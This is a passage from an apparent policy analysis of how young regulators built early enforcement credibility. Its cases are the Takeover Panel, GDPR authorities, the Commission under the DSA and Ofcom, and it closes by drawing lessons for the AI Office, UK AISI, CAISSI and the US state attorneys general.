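Datafin lost its challenge to the Takeover Panel. The court held that it could review the Panel's decisions because the Panel was in effect exercising public power, but said judges should normally let a decision stand during a bid and consider complaints afterwards. A company therefore gained little by suing just to cause delay. Guinness soon challenged the Panel too, in *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Guinness Plc*, over its refusal to postpone a hearing about Guinness's 1986 takeover of the drinks company Distillers.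 The Court of Appeal ruled against Guinness, and in 1989 the Panel made it pay about £85 million to former Distillers shareholders.

Parliament gave the Panel statutory powers in 2006, including the power to ask a court to enforce its rulings. The Panel had to use that power against Dave King, a businessman based in South Africa who had bought shares in Rangers, the Scottish football club, but did not make the offer to other shareholders that the Panel required. King did not depend on the City for his living, so its disapproval had less effect on him. The courts ordered him to comply. Oxford Law Blogs (2018) reported that judges would refuse to enforce a Panel ruling only in "rare" situations, though Wedlake Bell (2018), a law firm, stressed that the court had kept some discretion. In 2024 the Panel went to court again over rulings from the previous year, according to a judgment by Briggs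 (2024).

### Privacy rules and the websites that changed in a week

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018 and allowed national authorities to fine companies up to 4% of worldwide revenue. It is an unusually good test of perceived enforcement power because researchers could observe how thousands of businesses responded before anyone had punished them.

Most websites load software from outside vendors that sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and many of these vendors collect personal data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded every vendor used by more than 27,000 popular websites. An automated browser visited the sites 14 times between May and December 2018. It appeared to be in France, so the sites had to treat it as a European visitor.

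The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of about 15%. Roughly three-quarters of the fall came within a few days of the deadline, so most sites had waited until the last moment. By the end of the year the average was back where it had started. Use of advertising vendors, which the authorities had criticised most, fell by 24% at first and was still 6% below its starting level in December.

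The evidence only partly supports the idea that websites became afraid, saw that nothing happened and returned to their old practices. Sites restored just a third of the connections they had cut, and most of the recovery came from vendors they had not used before. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6% a year, which could explain around a fifth of the rebound. Johnson and colleagues suggest that weak enforcement contributed too, but they had no websites unaffected by the law for comparison.

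Enforcement was weak. The French authority, CNIL, fined Google €50 million in January 2019 over how it obtained consent for personalised advertising. But no authority fined a website over tracking cookies, the small files that many vendors use to recognise visitors, until December 2020, two and a half years after the deadline. CNIL then fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed.

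The researchers also tested whether a strict regulator made a difference. They used a 2008 survey in which 4,835 organisations that handled personal data compared their country's regulator with others in the EU. Germany and Sweden ranked as the strictest, and Bulgaria and Greece as the most lenient. The researchers gave each website a score based on where its European visitors lived.

Sites facing stricter regulators added back fewer vendors by the end of the year. The paper is inconsistent about whether these sites had also cut fewer at first, and once the researchers controlled for factors such as a site's popularity and number of advertisements, strictness alone had no statistically significant effect. There was a clearer link between vendor use and public attention. Sites used fewer vendors when people in their visitors' countries were searching for information about the GDPR, though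 this link was weaker where regulators were strict. One explanation is that websites expected lenient regulators to act only when the public was paying attention, and strict ones to act anyway. However, the strictness scores were ten years old, and searches reflect news coverage as well as fear of fines.

Websites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as those with mostly European visitors, perhaps because the maximum fine depended on worldwide revenue while their European business was worth little to them. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found cuts even at sites that served audiences outside the EU and were not bound by the law.

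Websites' use of vendors fell again in the spring of 2021, when CNIL set a deadline for compliance with its cookie rules. By then CNIL had imposed fines that other website operators could read about.

### The Commission's slow start with online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against the platform X, on 18 December 2023. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, according to *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026). This was the first fine under the DSA, and it came more than two years after the duties began.

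The Commission started with charges that were fairly easy to prove and left harder questions about illegal content open. It found that X's blue checkmark, which users could buy, misled people about who was genuine, and that X's public record of its advertisements was inadequate (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

X reportedly responded by calling for the EU to be disbanded, and the Trump administration criticised the fine, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the country. TikTok, which also faced complaints about its advertising records, settled with binding promises to show the full content of advertisements and update its records faster, according to GRC Report's *Europe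 Begins Digital Services Act Enforcement with X Fine*.

The Commission did little to use its first fine as a warning to others. It did not publish the decision, which became public in January 2026 only because a Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives released it (Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, thinks the EU is afraid to call the case a win.

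Enforcement then sped up. The Commission fined the online marketplaces Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million in July. Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, reports that counterfeit clothes and unsafe toys had stayed on AliExpress for weeks after being flagged, and that the company had not enforced its own penalties against bad sellers.

The Commission's work with Temu continued after a fine. In October the Commission backed the company's plan for correcting its violations (Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026)). Three weeks later it issued new preliminary findings against Temu. One of the problems was that Temu punished individual shops, so a trader who ran several could lose one and keep selling through the others (Rijo's *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (2026)).

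The first three DSA fines totalled €870 million, and two Chinese-owned marketplaces received €750 million (86%) of that. The Commission may have found it politically easier to fine Chinese companies than American ones. Or the cases may have been simpler, since an official can order a dangerous toy and have it tested. Meta, an American company under investigation since April 2024, had received no DSA fine by early December 2026. On 30 November, EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) reported that the Commission had accepted Meta's promises on handling complaints. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding on scam advertisements, which could lead to a fine.

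Much of the Act depends on platforms assessing their own risks, and the Commission has begun to punish poor assessments. Temu's assessment relied on general information about online shopping and did not examine how the platform's own recommendations might spread illegal goods. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, Sarah K (2026), writing for a group that campaigns for stricter platform regulation, sees such cases as proof that companies cannot "mark their own homework". The Commission needed more than two years of experience before it began punishing poor assessments.

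### Ofcom and the companies that would not pay

Ofcom began enforcing the Online Safety Act in March 2025. It can fine a service up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers stop dealing with a service, or to make internet providers block it.

The first fine came in October 2025, about seven months after enforcement began. Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, and added a daily penalty of £100. 4chan's lawyer had already said it would not pay. In August, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in a US federal court, arguing that its demands violated Americans' right to free speech.

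American courts do not normally enforce foreign regulatory fines, and 4chan has no known office or staff in Britain. Raising the fine from £20,000 to £20 million would make little difference, since Ofcom would be very unlikely to collect either sum. Blocking the site in Britain would hurt 4chan more, but British users could get around the block with software that hides their location.

Reddit, X and Pornhub, which had more to lose in Britain, all introduced age checks by July 2025, when the rules protecting children took effect. X also restricted Grok's image editing within days of Ofcom opening its investigation in January 2026, though other governments were pressing it too. Some smaller services blocked British visitors instead, which protects those visitors but leaves the service unchanged for everyone else.

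Uneven enforcement can also discourage a company that complies. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, stopped admitting new British users in February 2026 and complained that the law was sending people to sites that had ignored it. Aylo had a commercial reason to say so, but if customers can easily switch to a competitor that breaks the rules, a company that follows them has to pay for the checks and also loses business.

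### What made early credibility last

The table sets the five cases side by side. It counts time from the day each regulator opened or its main duties took effect.

| Regulator | Powers at the start | First test | Time to first sanction | What companies did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Older pollution laws, enforced through the courts | Notices to three cities, then Armco | About nine months to the Armco order, one of the earliest | Some fought; Armco settled | Stronger laws, then a loss of credibility in the early 1980s and a recovery |
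| Takeover Panel | None in law | Purchase of Gallaher shares, 1968 | A critical ruling within months, but no penalty | Two firms disputed the ruling; firms later complied as backing grew | Backing from the City and government; statutory powers in 2006 |
| Privacy authorities | Fines of up to 4% of revenue | The deadline of May 2018 | Eight months to the first large fine on Google; 30 months to the first over cookies | Websites cut vendors by 15%, then returned to the old number | Larger fines from December 2020 |
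| Commission under the DSA | Fines of up to 6% of turnover | X, December 2023 | 27 months | X attacked the fine; TikTok and Meta made commitments | Two larger fines within eight months of the first |
| Ofcom | Fines of up to 10% of revenue | 4chan | Seven months | Large services added age checks; 4chan refused to pay | More fines, and some services left Britain |

Ofcom imposed its first fine, £20,000 on 4chan, sooner than the EPA won its order against Armco. But Armco changed its plant while 4chan changed nothing, so speed alone doesn't explain the results. The EPA chose well-known targets, such as cities and a steelworks, that could not easily leave its jurisdiction. Ofcom's fine mainly showed that some companies were beyond its reach.

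Early visible action seems to help a young regulator's credibility when the target has something to lose. The privacy authorities took no action against websites over cookies for two and a half years, and most of the first week's change disappeared within seven months. The Commission was almost as slow to fine under the DSA, but it opened public proceedings within four months, so companies could see that cases were under way.

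A stronger body behind the regulator mattered most where the regulator was weak. The Panel could rely on the Stock Exchange, whose rules set out penalties for members that broke the code. The trade department had made no such explicit promise, but Donaldson did not doubt that it would use its powers against offenders if necessary. The Justice Department backed the EPA, but the White House tried to soften the Armco order. A powerful backer is therefore useful only if it keeps supporting the regulator when an important company complains. National privacy authorities had strong laws, but their governments often gave them too little money to enforce those laws.

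Only the Panel could call on a community able to shut offenders out. Exclusion requires members to depend on each other for business and to prefer an orderly market to the profit they could make by helping an offender. These two conditions rarely occur together. Exclusion worked on banks and brokers, but less well on King.

A regulator's power over foreign companies depends mainly on whether they want the local market, and less on the law's wording. Temu produced a plan for the Commission because it wants European shoppers, while 4chan had less to lose by ignoring Ofcom. In the GDPR study, however, the websites with the fewest European visitors cut the most vendors. A company that gets little from a market may comply more than it needs to, leave, or refuse to pay fines, and a regulator can't easily predict which.

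### Why famous cases mislead

The biggest weakness of the comparison is that histories tend to cover regulators that became important. Suppose 20 new regulators open with dramatic cases, 20 begin quietly, and five in each group become strong, so boldness makes no difference. If historians write about all five dramatic successes but only one quiet one, readers will find that five of the six successful regulators they read about were bold.

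Bold regulators can fail badly. In 1978 the US Federal Trade Commission, which had recently gained wider rulemaking powers, proposed restricting television advertising to young children. Industry campaigned against the proposal, and newspapers mocked the agency as a "national nanny". In 1980 Congress briefly let the agency's funding lapse and took away part of its power over children's advertising. This case alone might suggest that a new regulator should avoid an early fight with a big industry, the opposite of the lesson someone might draw from the EPA.

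The sources also present some of the cases favourably. Much of the EPA's story comes from its own historian and from Ruckelshaus, who recalled it two decades later. The Datafin judgment describes the Panel at its most respected, after 18 years of practice. It is too early to know how the DSA and Ofcom cases will end.

An inspector can measure cyanide in a river, but experts still disagree about how to measure the danger a model poses. Public anger about pollution also lasted for years, which gave Ruckelshaus support that an AI regulator might not have between incidents.

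### The closest precedent for each AI body

The AI Office most resembles the Commission under the DSA. Under both laws, the Commission imposes the fines, bases them on worldwide turnover, and faces some of the same companies and the same hostility from Washington. Both laws also make companies assess their own risks. If the AI Office were as slow as the DSA team, its first fine would come around November 2028. However, it sent its first formal questions after 22 days, compared with about seven weeks under the DSA.

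The AI Office has some disadvantages, however, compared with the DSA team, which Christoph points out had more staff and years of experience enforcing competition law. The DSA also lets the Commission impose periodic penalties on a company until it complies, a power the AI Act does not clearly provide. The privacy authorities are a second, less encouraging precedent, because AI developers, like the websites those authorities regulate, may have done the most to comply around the date the law took effect. But a few frontier developers are easier to monitor than thousands of websites.

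UK AISI resembles the Takeover Panel in the summer of 1968. It has respected experts and works quickly with a small group of companies that know each other, but no other body has promised to punish a company that ignores its findings. The British government could supply some of that backing without a new regulator, for example by refusing to buy models from any developer that denies the institute access. The government would have less leverage than the Stock Exchange had over brokers, because British contracts are a small part of a frontier developer's business. If Parliament passes the inspection clause proposed in October, Ofcom would be a better comparison. A British inspector could then demand entry to a laboratory in California and run into the same difficulty Ofcom had with 4chan, although the leading American developers have far more British customers to lose than 4chan does.

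CAISSI is closer to the Panel as the Court of Appeal described it, because it cannot compel anyone but is backed by bodies with real power. The Commerce Department has already used export controls against one developer, and other agencies award valuable contracts. But developers cannot look up what will follow a bad result from CAISSI, whereas the Exchange's rules set out what would follow if the Panel found against a stockbroker, who could also appeal to a committee.

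The state attorneys general are most like the early EPA. They take well-known companies to court under laws written for other purposes, as Ruckelshaus did with the 1899 statute, and they draw on public anger about harm to children. They need no new agency, and OpenAI cannot easily give up its customers in eight or nine states. Unlike the EPA, they have no federal support. Ruckelshaus wanted a national agency so that polluters could not play states off against each other, whereas Congress has been discussing a law that would override some state AI rules.
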